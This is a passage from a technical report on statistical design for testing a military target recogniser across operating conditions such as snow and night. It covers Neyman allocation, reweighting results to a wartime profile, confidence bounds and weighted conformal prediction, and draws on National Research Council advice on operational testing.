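The standard error is the square root of the total, or 4.2 percentage points. A rough 95% range for the wartime failure rate is two standard errors either side of 16.0%, or about 8% to 24%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 vehicles in snow. Adding one vehicle in snow to the test would reduce the variance about 150,000 times as much as adding one in the desert.

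### How many demands to run in each condition

Suppose the testers can repeat the test with another 1,000 demands. They could divide them equally among the four conditions, or in proportion to the profile they expect. A third rule, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest possible variance. One more demand in stratum i reduces the variance by about qᵢ²θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)/nᵢ². While that reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, testers can gain by moving a demand across. The gains run out when

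nᵢ is proportional to qᵢ√(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ))

The figure for snow is 0.40 × √(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.183. The figures for all four conditions add up to 0.326, so snow gets 56% of the demands. If demands differ in cost, testers also divide each figure by the square root of the cost. If a demand in snow cost four times as much as the others, snow's figure would be halved.

The table compares the rules for two wars. The cold-weather war has the wartime profile from the running example, and the desert war has the same mix of operating conditions as the original test.

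| Allocation | Desert | Summer | Night | Snow | Standard error, cold war | Standard error, desert war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 600 | 250 | 130 | 20 | 4.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Proportional to the cold war | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Neyman, for the cold war | 43 | 120 | 276 | 561 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |

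To match the precision of the Neyman allocation in a cold-weather war, testers would need about 1,130 demands under the proportional rule, 1,630 under the equal rule and 16,400 in the original mix. Most of the improvement therefore comes from testing enough in snow, and the exact formula adds little. If the war is in the desert instead, the Neyman allocation is the worst of the four. An equal split does fairly well in both wars, so it is a sensible choice for testers who distrust their forecast.

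Neyman's rule also requires a guess at the failure rates, which are what the test is meant to measure. The guess can be poor without doing much harm. If the testers expected a 5% failure rate in snow when the true rate was 30%, they would run 378 demands there instead of 561, and the standard error would be 1.1 points. A guess of zero is more dangerous, because the rule then assigns that stratum no demands. A recogniser that fails on 10% of vehicles at night has a 35% chance of making no errors in a pilot test of ten, so testers should set a minimum number of demands for every stratum, whatever the pilot results.

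The demands within a stratum still have to be independent. If the testers get their snow demands by filming 28 video sequences of 20 frames each, and frames from the same sequence have a correlation of 0.5, the 560 frames provide only as much information as about 53 independent demands. Snow alone would then contribute a standard error of 2.5 points.

### Likely scenarios or many scenarios

Statisticians advising the US military in the 1990s faced the same choice with far smaller samples. In *Improving Operational Test Planning and Design*, the National Research Council (1998) asked whether testers should concentrate on the most likely scenarios in the OMS/MP or spread their runs over many scenarios that stress a system in different ways. In one example, testers with eight runs could make two each in the desert, the tropics, the Arctic and the mountains, or five in the desert and one in each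 of the others.

Testers could divide eight runs evenly among four environments, with two in each, or concentrate them, with five in the desert and one in each of the others. If every run is equally variable and the four environments are equally common in use, the concentrated plan's estimate of average performance has 60% more variance than the even plan's. If the desert accounts for 70% of use and the others for 10% each, the even plan's estimate has about twice the variance of the concentrated plan's. For estimating performance in the Arctic alone, two runs are always better than one, though both are too few to be much use. The National Research Council concluded that the choice of plan depends on the goal of the test.

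Military requirements usually set a goal for the average. If a missile must have a hit rate of 80%, the National Research Council explains, testers could calculate that rate as an average over scenarios "weighted by their frequency and military importance". These two weights do different jobs. Suppose planners decide that a failure at night matters three times as much as any other failure. For the recogniser in the cold war, the weighted failure rate is then

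(0.10 × 2% + 0.20 × 4% + 3 × 0.30 × 10% + 0.40 × 30%) / 1.6 ≈ 13.8%

The 1.6 is the sum of the new weights. The recogniser still fails on 16.0% of vehicles, so a commander who used 13.8% to predict the number of failures would expect too few. According to *Use of Experimental Design in Operational Testing*, a chapter of a 1995 National Academies interim report, the Pentagon gives more weight in an OMS/MP both to combinations of conditions that seem more likely and to those of greater military importance, so readers may not be able to separate the two weights. Planners who want a failure rate need the frequencies alone.

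An average can also hide poor performance in particular environments. The National Academies give the example of two missiles that each have a 60% hit rate. The first hits 60% of the time in every environment, while the second always hits in three fifths of the environments and always misses in the rest. An army could work around the second missile's weakness if it knew in which environments the missile missed.

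A National Academies panel reviewed the Army's plans for testing the Stryker. Army testers believed that they had to divide their test missions in the proportions of the OMS/MP. *Statistical Design*, a chapter of the panel's review, calls this constraint unnecessary, because the Army can test in other proportions and then weight the results to get an average that matches the OMS/MP. The panel accepted that copying the OMS/MP may work well when the only aim is to confirm that average. To learn how the vehicle performs in each scenario, it preferred to run the same number of test missions in each, assuming that results are equally variable in every scenario.

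The Stryker's later use in Iraq supports the panel. The planned split was 20% hard-road and 80% cross-country driving, but crews in Iraq reported roughly the reverse. If test miles are equally variable on both kinds of ground, a test that followed the plan would need 3.25 times as many miles as one that matched actual use to estimate performance in Iraq with the same precision. A test with half its miles on each kind of ground would need only 1.36 times as many.

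The panel also wanted the Army to use what it already knew when designing the test. According to background documents, the Army expected the Stryker to be clearly better than existing light infantry in urban and high-intensity missions, but thought that any difference in low-intensity missions might not matter in practice. The panel suggested testing less in low-intensity missions and more in intense urban fighting, to learn how large the advantage was. It called relying on prior knowledge a catch-22, because good estimates of performance make it easier to design an efficient test but also make the test less necessary. The Army could address this by testing in two phases, the first to learn where the system does well or badly and the second to confirm its performance in the best and worst scenarios. It would then have to book ranges and soldiers twice, which the panel acknowledged might not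 be practical.

Such information could have changed the plan for an earlier Army test of the Longbow version of the Apache helicopter, which called for 320 trials at night and 256 by day. The National Academies' *Upgrading Statistical Methods for Testing and Evaluation* argues that the difference between the new and old helicopters probably varied much more at night, so an efficient plan would have had relatively more night trials. This applies Neyman's rule to a comparison. If night results had twice the standard deviation and both conditions had equal weight, the rule would give 384 trials at night and 192 by day.

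Operational testers have one good reason to stay near typical conditions, which is that readers may mistake a poor result in a rare, extreme scenario for a judgment of the whole system. Reporting each condition separately, with its share of use, would reduce that risk. The National Academies continued to press for harder tests. In *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), they urged testers to look for failure modes early and under demanding conditions. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, adopted some of the statistical advice. Its *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) included a training course on the design of experiments and examples from air warfare tests.

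### The cost of a claim in every condition

A commander may want a guarantee for each condition, since the unit could spend a whole winter in the worst one. Such guarantees are expensive. To support an upper bound of 1% on a failure rate with 95% confidence, testers need 299 demands without a failure. For an average over a known profile, 299 demands drawn from that profile are enough. For a separate claim in every stratum, they need 299 in each. Six yes-or-no conditions, such as snow, darkness and netting, make 2⁶ = 64 strata, and

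64 × 299 = 19,136

Even this number of demands supports only 64 separate claims, one for each stratum. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 96%. If testers want 95% confidence that all 64 bounds hold at once, they can divide the 5% by 64. Each stratum then needs 712 failure-free demands, or 45,568 in total.

A good recogniser would also be unlikely to pass. If it fails on 0.1% of demands in every stratum, a tenth of the rate the requirement allows, it should fail about 19 times over 19,136 demands, and it has almost no chance of finishing without a failure. Testers could allow one failure per stratum, but they would then need 473 demands in each.

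Comparisons between systems also need more trials when they are made separately for each operating condition. According to the National Research Council, the Army's test plan for the Longbow aimed to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points in the probability of a hit, with a 10% risk each of a false positive and a false negative. This required about 325 firing opportunities for each helicopter. Detecting the same improvement separately by day and by night would take about twice as many, and program managers often could not pay for even 325.

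When a condition is tested only a few times, its failure rate can remain very uncertain. The National Academies recommend reporting the uncertainty for each important scenario, even one with only two runs. Even if both runs succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 78%.

### Factorial designs

Testers need fewer demands if a condition has about the same effect in different strata. For example, snow might add about the same number of failures by day as at night. Every demand in snow would then help measure its effect, whatever the other conditions.

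A factorial design tests combinations of conditions. The National Academies' *A Short History of Experimental Design, with Commentary for Operational Testing* compares two ways to use 24 observations to test three conditions, each of which is either present or absent. In the first, testers change one condition at a time, making four observations with it and four without. The difference between the two averages has a variance of σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2, where σ² is the variance of one observation. In the second, they test all eight combinations three times each. Twelve observations now have the condition and twelve do not, so the variance is σ²/12 + σ²/12 = σ²/6. The variance is a third as large because each observation counts towards all three comparisons.

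Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Four conditions with five levels each make 625 combinations. A fractional factorial design tests only a carefully chosen subset. For snow, darkness and netting, testers could use four of the eight combinations: snow only, darkness only, netting only, and all three together. Each condition is present in two of these and absent in two. With six yes-or-no conditions, 8 of the 64 combinations are enough to estimate the separate effect of each condition.

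These savings depend on the conditions not interacting. In an invented example, a recogniser fails on 2% of vehicles in easy conditions. Snow and darkness each add 8 percentage points, and when they occur together they add another 30 on top of that. Netting has no effect.

| Combination tested | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Netting only | 2% |
| Snow only | 10% |
| Darkness only | 10% |
| All three | 48% |

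The average is 25% with netting and 10% without it, so the testers would conclude that netting adds 15 percentage points. They would have mistaken the joint effect of snow and darkness for an effect of netting, and a larger sample of the same four combinations would only make them more confident. They would need to test some of the missing combinations, such as snow and darkness without netting, to find the mistake.

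### Regression across conditions

Some conditions, such as range or viewing angle, vary continuously. Regression fits a formula to the results so that tests at one distance help estimate performance at another. The National Research Council gives a hypothetical example in which testers fire a missile once in each of eight conditions (at 1, 2, 3 and 4 miles, with and without smoke) and measure how far it misses.

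| Assumption | Variance of the estimate for one condition |
|---|---|
| None | σ² |
| Smoke adds the same amount at every distance | 0.625σ² |
| The miss also grows in a straight line with distance | 0.475σ² at 1 and 4 miles, 0.275σ² at 2 and 3 miles |

At the middle distances, the strongest assumption reduces the variance of the estimates more than tripling the number of shots would. But if the assumption is false, the estimates will be wrong, and their smaller variance will not reveal the error.

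Shaya's radar experiments can be used to check the straight-line assumption for recognisers. Networks trained at a depression angle of 15° scored 88.0% at that angle and 22.4% at 60°. A straight line between these scores predicts 66% at 30°, but the networks scored 54.6%. The line is closer at 45°, where it predicts 44% and the networks scored 41.0%. Extending a line beyond the tested range is much riskier. The line through the scores at 15° and 30° predicts an accuracy of minus 12% at 60°.

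A different formula can prevent impossible answers but may still be wrong. The invented recogniser described earlier failed on 2% of vehicles in easy conditions, 10% in snow, 15% when half hidden, and 60% when half hidden in snow. Testers who had only the first three rates and added the effects would predict 23% for the fourth. Logistic regression, which multiplies the odds of failure instead and always gives a rate between 0% and 100%, would predict 49%. Both formulas fit the three known rates exactly, so only tests of half-hidden vehicles in snow could show that both are too optimistic.

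The most efficient test under an assumed formula may leave no way to check that formula. The National Academies explain that if performance changes in a straight line between 3 and 4 miles, testers can best estimate the slope by taking half the shots at each end. But shots at only two distances cannot reveal a curve, so it is worth moving a few to the middle. According to the National Research Council, testers also learn most from the middle when a curve is flat at both ends. A missile almost always hits at very short range and almost never at very long range, so the most informative shots are at the ranges in between, where the hit rate falls fastest.

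A later National Academies report suggests using such models to combine developmental and operational tests. Engineers often test at the extremes during development, whereas operational tests tend to cover the middle of the range. If both kinds of test record the same variables, analysts can fit a curve to the developmental results and check whether it predicts the operational ones. For a recogniser, they would also have to check that developers had not retrained it between the two kinds of test.

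### Combinatorial coverage

Software testers often require only that certain combinations of conditions occur at least once. In pairwise coverage, the most common version, the test set must include every pair of values from any two conditions, such as snow with darkness and snow with daylight. Six yes-or-no conditions have 60 such pairs, and six well-chosen test cases can cover them all because each case contains 15 pairs.

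Covering every pair of conditions in a few test cases is very efficient for ordinary software, in which a fault may make the program fail every time two settings occur together. A recogniser may fail only some of the time. If it fails on 30% of vehicles in snow and darkness, a single test of that pair will miss the problem 70% of the time, and testers need nine tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Some failures may also need three conditions at once. Six conditions with two values each have 160 possible triples of values, and six test cases can contain at most 120 of them, so at least 40 go untested.

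Coverage therefore helps testers avoid leaving out a combination they could easily have included. It does not give a failure rate, because a test set can reach 100% coverage with one demand per pair. Testers can use a covering set to decide which strata need at least a few demands, then distribute the remaining demands by one of the allocation rules.

### Dubin's challenge

The problem is hardest when there are fewer tests than conditions. Henry Dubin, technical director of the Army's operational test command, asked the National Research Council panel how to choose a few test scenarios to learn about performance in many. The panel called this Dubin's challenge and gave an early treatment of it in an appendix to the National Academies' *Statistical Methods for Testing and Evaluating Defense Systems* (1995).

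The Army had eight missiles for its test of the Army Tactical Missile System with the Brilliant Anti-Tank submunition. Each missile released 13 submunitions, which listened for moving vehicles and then homed in on them with infrared seekers. According to the National Academies, the factors likely to matter, including range, formation and threat, made 72 combinations. Those factors did not include weather, although wind, rain and cloud could affect the submunitions. The test instruments worked badly in rain, so it was hard to test on wet days.

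The plan labeled several of the eight events "night" tests, but the Army intended to fly all of them in daylight for safety and data collection. "Night" meant only that the target vehicles would drive more slowly and closer together, as tanks do in the dark. Separate results for day and night would therefore not have shown how the infrared seekers worked after sunset.

Testers have t tests to divide among m scenarios. If t is at least m, they can treat each scenario as a stratum. When the scenarios have equal weights, equal costs and the same variance σ², an equal split gives the estimated average across scenarios a variance of σ²/t and the estimate for each scenario a variance of mσ²/t. With 40 tests and 8 scenarios, each scenario gets 5 tests, and its estimate has eight times the variance of the average. If t is smaller than m, some scenarios have no tests, and the National Research Council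 sees no way to proceed without assuming that the scenarios have features in common.

The panel proposed two ways to choose which scenarios to test. One uses multidimensional scaling, which turns judgements of similarity into a map where similar scenarios lie close together. Testers could test a few scenarios spread across the map and estimate performance in the others from the results nearby. The other uses Bayesian design, in which analysts write down what they believe about performance in every scenario and choose the tests that should reduce their uncertainty the most. The panel wanted both methods tried on real data where the answers were already known.

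Both approaches rely on people knowing which scenarios are alike for the system under test. Engineers can judge this for a truck's suspension because they understand what strains it, but it is harder to judge for a recogniser. An officer might consider two night scenarios alike because the terrain, range and tanks are the same, even though the engines are hot in one and cold in the other. A small pilot test in both scenarios would show how similar they are more reliably than the officer's judgement, but it would use some of the few tests available.

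The Army's own plan for testing the missile was to make most of the eight flights near one central scenario and vary conditions around it. The National Academies saw some merit in this if commanders cared mainly about that scenario. The Army would then use the flights to calibrate a simulation, which would extrapolate from 21 remotely controlled vehicles to a battalion of about 150. The flights could show whether the simulation was accurate near the central scenario, but they would provide little evidence of its accuracy under other conditions.

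### Choosing which recordings to label

Labelling is the main expense when testers use recordings. An army with 100,000 field recordings can run the recogniser on all of them overnight and pay people to label only some, but it has to choose which ones.

Dong and colleagues cite two methods for sampling recordings. Li and colleagues (2019) divide the recordings into strata using information from the network. Guerriero and colleagues (2021) pick recordings using signs that the network may have made a mistake, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. A recording that was twice as likely as another to enter the sample counts half as much in the average. The estimate is then right on average, even though failures are overrepresented in the sample.

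An invented example shows where the savings come from. Suppose the recogniser has high confidence on 90% of recordings and fails on 1% of those, while it has low confidence on the other 10% and fails on 40% of those. Its overall failure rate is 4.9%.

| Sampling method | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1,000 |
| Two strata, in proportion to their size | 706 |
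| Two strata, Neyman allocation | 412 |

Under the Neyman allocation, people would label 266 high-confidence recordings and 146 low-confidence ones. A simple random sample of 412 would contain only about 41 low-confidence recordings, the group in which the recogniser makes most of its mistakes.

The saving shrinks if the confidence scores are poor, as they were in the Air Force trial of 2021. Suppose that in a new theatre, the recogniser in the example fails on 4.9% of recordings whatever its confidence. If the testers keep the old allocation, the estimate will still be right on average, but they will need 28% more labels than they would with a simple random sample to reach the same precision. They can guard against this by first labelling a small random sample and checking whether failures are more common among the low-confidence recordings.

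## Reweighting results to another profile

Once a war has begun, analysts can restate a finished test for the new mix of conditions without rerunning it, provided the testers kept a separate count for each stratum. They only have to replace each stratum's old share with its new one, which is how the invented recogniser's 4.1% became 16.0%.

Health statisticians call the same calculation direct standardisation. A county with many retired people has more deaths per head than one with many students, even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both. To correct for this, statisticians apply each county's death rates by age group to one standard population, as Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022) describe in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*.

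Analysts can also weight each demand by its probability in the new profile divided by its probability in the old one. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

| Condition | Share of test | Share of wartime demands | Weight of one demand | Test demands | Total weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert day | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 600 | 100 | 12 | 2 |
| Temperate summer | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 250 | 200 | 10 | 8 |
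| Night infrared | 13% | 30% | 2.3 | 130 | 300 | 13 | 30 |
| Snow | 2% | 40% | 20 | 20 | 400 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 41 | 160 |

The weighted failures come to 160 out of 1,000, which is 16.0% again. Weighting individual demands is more useful when a condition varies continuously, as range does. If vehicles at about 2 kilometres are three times as common in the war as in the test, each test vehicle at that range gets a weight of 3.

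Both versions assume that the failure rate within each stratum stays the same. If the snow is deeper than on the range and the recogniser fails on 45% of vehicles in it instead of 30%, the wartime rate is 22.0%. Both versions also assume that testers covered every condition in the new profile. A condition that never occurred in the test has a test probability of zero, so calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. The analyst cannot tell from the arithmetic whether either assumption is false.

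### Effective sample size

The 20 vehicles in snow carry 40% of the total weight, and each counts as much as 120 vehicles in the desert. One more failure in snow would have raised the estimate from 16.0% to 18.0%. The weighted result is therefore much less precise than one would expect from 1,000 demands.

The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size. If every outcome has variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of n outcomes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

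n = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 8,869 ≈ 113

Snow accounts for 8,000 of the 8,869. Owen (2018) gives a more extreme case in *Monte Carlo*. He wanted to estimate the chance that a software project with ten tasks would take more than 70 days. This happened in only 2 of 10,000 ordinary simulations, so he made every task four times as long on average and used weights to correct for the change. The 10,000 weighted simulations had an effective sample size of about 4.9, and one of them had 43% of the weight.

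The formula is only a rough guide, because it ignores how often the recogniser fails in each condition. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) object in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and very badly for another. In the running example, the formula gives an effective sample size of 113, but the standard error of 4.2 percentage points is what a random sample of only about 77 wartime demands would give, because the most heavily weighted stratum also has the most variable results. If the failure rates in snow and desert were swapped, the same weights would give an estimate as precise as one from a random sample of about 307 demands.

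Elvira and colleagues also point out that the formula depends only on the weights, so it does not account for repeated data. If the 20 demands in snow were 20 video frames of one tank, the formula would still give 113.

### Bounds when a few demands carry most of the weight

Many analysts would calculate an upper bound by adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, which assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) considers this useful for a stratified sample when all the sample sizes are moderate to large. Twenty vehicles in snow are too few, especially if the recogniser gets them all right. The observed variance in snow is then zero, so the calculation puts the failure rate there at zero with no uncertainty.

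Suppose the true failure rate in snow is 10%, which makes the wartime rate 8.0%. About 12% of tests would have no failures among the 20 vehicles in snow. In nearly all of those, the normal bound would be below 8.0%, so the bound would be too low far more often than the permitted 5%.

The table compares the normal bound with two safer ones, for the actual result and for a test with no failures in snow.

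| | 6 failures in snow | No failures in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated wartime failure rate | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Normal 95% upper bound | 22.9% | 5.4% |
| Fay–Feuer 95% upper bound | 28% | 10% |
| Sum of separate bounds | 30% | 15% |

Talih and colleagues report that no exact confidence interval is known for a weighted sum of counts like this one. They recommend a method by Fay and Feuer, which adds one imaginary failure to the stratum with the largest weight and then calculates the upper bound from a gamma distribution. Nobody has proved that the method always achieves its stated coverage, but it has done so in every simulation so far. Three narrower versions of the interval sometimes had less than 95% coverage when a county's age mix differed sharply from the standard population's. A wartime profile that differs sharply from the test profile poses the same difficulty.

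The method in the last row does have a proof. Analysts calculate an exact bound for each stratum, multiply it by the stratum's share and add the results. All four bounds have to hold at once, so each is allowed a quarter of the 5% risk of error. At that stricter level, the bound for snow is about 57%. The combined bound is loose because it allows for bad luck in all four conditions together.

Statisticians have developed tighter methods that also avoid the normal approximation. *Sequential stratified inference for the mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) tests the overall average directly by combining evidence across strata, and lets testers check the results as they arrive and stop when they like. The method in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) requires only a known range for each result. It applies to the running example because a weighted demand always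 scores between 0 and 20.

### Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for a test without failures

For a test without failures, Bishop and Povyakalo multiply the ordinary bound by the largest weight, which gave about 6% for the invented recogniser. Their derivation works like spending a fixed budget. If stratum i has nᵢ tests and a failure probability θᵢ, the chance of passing them all is about e^(−Σnᵢθᵢ). This falls to 5% when

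Σ nᵢθᵢ = ln(20) ≈ 3.0

The worst case that fits the results therefore has 3.0 expected failures to spend. An expected failure in stratum i adds qᵢ/nᵢ to the wartime failure rate. That is 0.40/20 = 2 percentage points in snow but only 0.02 in the desert, so the worst case spends everything on snow and reaches 3.0 × 2 = 6.0 points. (Without the approximation, it is 5.6.)

Applying the rule of three to the effective sample size gives a 95% upper bound of 3/113, or 2.7%, which is too low. A recogniser that fails on 10% of vehicles in snow and never anywhere else has a wartime failure rate of 4.0%, but it would pass all 1,000 tests about 12% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound allows. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an equivalent earlier formula by Ehrenberger because it can produce bounds that are too low.

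Their method can also cover a profile that nobody knows, as long as planners can set a maximum share for every condition. If no condition will exceed 60% of demands, a bound of 5% requires

(0.60 / 0.05) × 3.0 = 36

failure-free tests in each condition. The bound then holds for every mix within that limit.

### When the profile is uncertain

Planners are more likely to give a range than a single figure. Suppose they expect snow to make up between 10% and 60% of demands, while the other conditions keep their proportions to one another. The recogniser fails on 6.67% of demands outside snow, so with a share s of snow the estimated failure rate is

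s × 30% + (1 − s) × 6.67%

This gives 9.0% when s is 10% and 20.7% when s is 60%. The relationship is linear, so any share between 10% and 60% gives a result between 9.0% and 20.7%.

If each condition's share has its own range, analysts can find the worst mix by giving every condition its minimum share, then assigning the remainder to the conditions with the highest failure rates first, up to their maximums. Suppose the ranges are 5–40% for desert, 10–40% each for summer and night, and 10–60% for snow. The worst mix is 60% snow, 25% night, 10% summer and 5% desert, with a failure rate of 21.0%. Starting with the lowest failure rates instead gives the best mix, with a failure rate of 6.4%.

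A 95% upper bound on the failure rate can cover a whole range of profiles without splitting the 5% chance of error between the two ends of the range. By the Fay–Feuer method, the bound is about 13% with 10% snow and 38% with 60% snow. The true failure rate is highest at one of these two limits, and the bound there has at most a 5% chance of being too low. The larger bound, 38%, therefore covers every mix in the range with 95% confidence. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) applies this classical principle to comparisons in which one system has to be better than another under every mix in a set.

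If any mix is possible, perhaps because the enemy is looking for the worst mix, only snow's estimated rate of 30% and its upper bound of about 51% matter. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) suggests a single interval for the largest or smallest value across strata when the strata have little data or very unequal amounts of it.

Distributionally robust methods guard against the worst profile within a chosen distance of the expected one. With a total variation distance of 0.10 from the expected wartime profile, the worst change moves 10% of all demands from the desert to snow, which raises the failure rate from 16.0% to 18.8%. Knowing the failure rate for each condition gives a much lower limit on the overall rate. At a distance of 0.55 from the test profile, the general guarantee was a failure rate of at most 59%. If the four rates stay as observed,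 the worst mix at that distance gives 19.5%.

*Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) uses similar reasoning to decide which parts of a program to test. In its numerical example, a tester who relies on a wrong guess about the profile delivers much less reliable software than they would have with the best choice, while a robust choice does acceptably across the possible profiles. But the robust choice may not be the best one for any of them. For example, an army that prepares for 60% snow will be overcautious in a mild winter.

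Unlabelled images from the war can narrow the range with little work, since someone only has to note whether each one shows snow. With 400 independent images, an estimated snow share of 40% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Snow's failure rate is 23.3 points above the average of the other conditions, so the uncertainty in the share adds an error of about 0.6 points to the estimated failure rate. Having only 20 test vehicles in snow adds about 4.1 points. *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection* (2026) finds in another setting that using estimated shares does little harm if the strata give similar results or the unlabelled sample is large.

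### Conditions that nobody tested

Suppose 10% of wartime demands come in fog and the test had no fog. Nothing in the results rules out failure on every one of them. If a share u of demands is new, the wartime failure rate is at most

(1 − u) × rate in tested conditions + u

With the other conditions in their expected proportions, this is 0.90 × 16.0% + 10% = 24.4%. If the recogniser never failed in fog, the rate would be 14.4%. Adding u to the original figure is simpler and slightly more cautious, and gives 26.0%. Bishop and Povyakalo's budget argument leads to the same allowance, because assuming failure in a stratum with no tests uses none of the budget.

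Analysts who leave fog out and scale the other shares up to 100% get 16.0%, but this implicitly assumes that fog is exactly as hard as the average of the other conditions. An expert might argue that fog is no harder than snow, which would limit the total to 17.4%. That could be reasonable, but the report should state that it is a judgement.

A small test can remove most of the allowance. If the recogniser made no errors on 20 vehicles in fog, the 95% upper bound for fog would be 13.9%, and fog's contribution would fall from 10 points to about 1.4. A condition this common is well worth testing with 20 demands.

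The allowance covers only conditions that someone recognises as new. In the earlier example, tanks with cold engines would have counted as "night infrared", so u would have been zero even though the test contained hardly any such tanks. Setting u also requires a forecast, and nobody could have estimated the share of vehicles with striped paint before anyone had painted one.

### Weighted conformal prediction

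Conformal prediction makes the recogniser output a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right label. For a 90% guarantee, it works roughly as follows.

1. Take labelled demands that the developers did not use for training. Score each by 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct label, so that a high score means a surprising answer.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of the scores do not exceed, with a small correction for sample size.
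3. For a new image, list every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85 and the model gives a new image 60% for "tank", 30% for "truck" and 10% for "bus", the scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The output is "tank or truck".

The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, but it requires the new image to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended it to a new mix of inputs by counting each score in proportion to its importance weight. The new image also receives a weight, and the method treats its score as infinitely high. This precaution matters when similar images were rare in the test. Suppose the test had only 2 vehicles in snow among its 1,000, so each has a weight of 200. A new image in snow would hold 200/1,200, or 17%, of the total weight. That is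 more than the 10% allowed for errors, so the method lists every label, which is certain to include the right one but gives the user no information.

Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, predicting a range for the sound level instead of a set of labels. They shifted the mix of inputs artificially and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits of the data.

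| Setting | Share of ranges containing the true value (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| Same mix, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| New mix, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| New mix, exact weights | 90.8% |
| New mix, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The average recovered, but the result varied more between splits. The researchers reproduced this extra variation by running the ordinary method on a sample reduced to the effective sample size.

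To estimate the weights, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier assigns an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This worked with five measurements per aerofoil, only two of which had shifted. It would be harder with images, because a classifier can easily distinguish a snowy field from a desert, and the weight becomes enormous as p approaches 1. One of the classifiers in the aerofoil experiment sometimes gave a p of exactly 1, so the researchers capped p at 0.99.

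They also suggest avoiding this by calculating the weights from a simple condition alone, if only that condition has changed and inputs under each of its values look the same as before. For a recogniser, the weights would be the 0.17, 0.8, 2.3 and 20, and the method would depend on the same assumption as ordinary reweighting. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the correct answer for a given input must not change and that the weights must be accurate. Decoys could violate the first requirement.

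The 90% is also an average over all demands. If 40% of the vehicles in a war were seen in snow, sets that contained the right label for 78% of those vehicles and 98% of the rest would meet the target. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee 90% for every possible input, whatever the distribution, without giving answers too wide to be useful. The guarantee also does not cover how often the recogniser's top label is wrong, so it cannot replace a failure rate.

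Later researchers have relaxed some of the conditions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes versions for label shift, for results that adapt to the neighbourhood of each input, and for weights fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the standard weighted method assumes the new distribution does not depend on the data already collected, and discusses extensions for cases where it does. An enemy who changes tactics after watching the recogniser creates this dependence, but analysts would need to know how the enemy chooses its tactics, which it has good reason to hide.

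### One number or a table

Anyone with a table of results by condition can do these calculations for the conditions they expect. The overall figure of 4.1%, with an upper bound of 5.3%, isn't enough to do them. A table also shows that the testers saw only 20 vehicles in snow, which matters to a commander deploying to a cold country.

But a buyer needs a rule as well as a table to decide whether to accept a system, and the contractor needs to know that rule in advance. With 64 rows to choose from, a supplier could advertise the best results and a critic could cite the worst. Analysts could also try many profiles after the test and report the one that suits them.

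Hait adds a statistical argument for the single number. If only one mix matters and testers know it beforehand, they can draw demands directly from that mix and calculate one bound. In his simplified case, keeping a separate guarantee for each of J equally common strata and adding them up makes the bound at least √J times as wide. With 64 strata, the bound is at least 8 times as wide, and testers would need about 64 times as many demands to make it as narrow as the single bound. He recommends separate guarantees only when someone needs results for individual strata or may change the mix later, as armies may.

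Printing the counts does not reduce precision, because the bounds are wide only when they must hold for every row at once. A test report could therefore give the failures and demands in each condition, followed by one headline figure for a profile that the buyer and supplier agreed on before the test. The headline could read "16.0% for 10% desert, 20% summer, 30% night and 40% snow", and the next user could replace those shares with their own.

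According to Talih and colleagues, the US National Center for Health Statistics would suppress or flag death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths. By that rule, the recogniser's overall result of 16.0%, based on 41 failures, would appear without a warning, although three quarters of it comes from 6 failures in snow. The snow row is the most important in the table, so it is better to print it with its upper bound of 51% than to suppress it. A table of weaknesses would help an enemy, which is a good reason to classify it but not to keep it from the units that use the recogniser.

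Even a simple choice between two recognisers can depend on the table. Suppose the buyer compares the invented recogniser, A, with a rival, B, that fails on 8% of vehicles in the desert, 8% in summer, 12% at night and 18% in snow.

| Profile | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test mix | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| Colder war | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Snow only | 30.0% | 18.0% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would choose A. If the other conditions keep their wartime proportions, B is better whenever snow makes up more than about 22% of demands, so the choice depends on the forecast of snow. It also depends on A's failure rate in snow, which is estimated from those 20 vehicles. If the true rate were 20%, B would be better only when snow made up more than about 62% of demands. Testing A on more vehicles in snow might therefore help the buyer more than a better forecast.

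## Detecting a changed profile in the field

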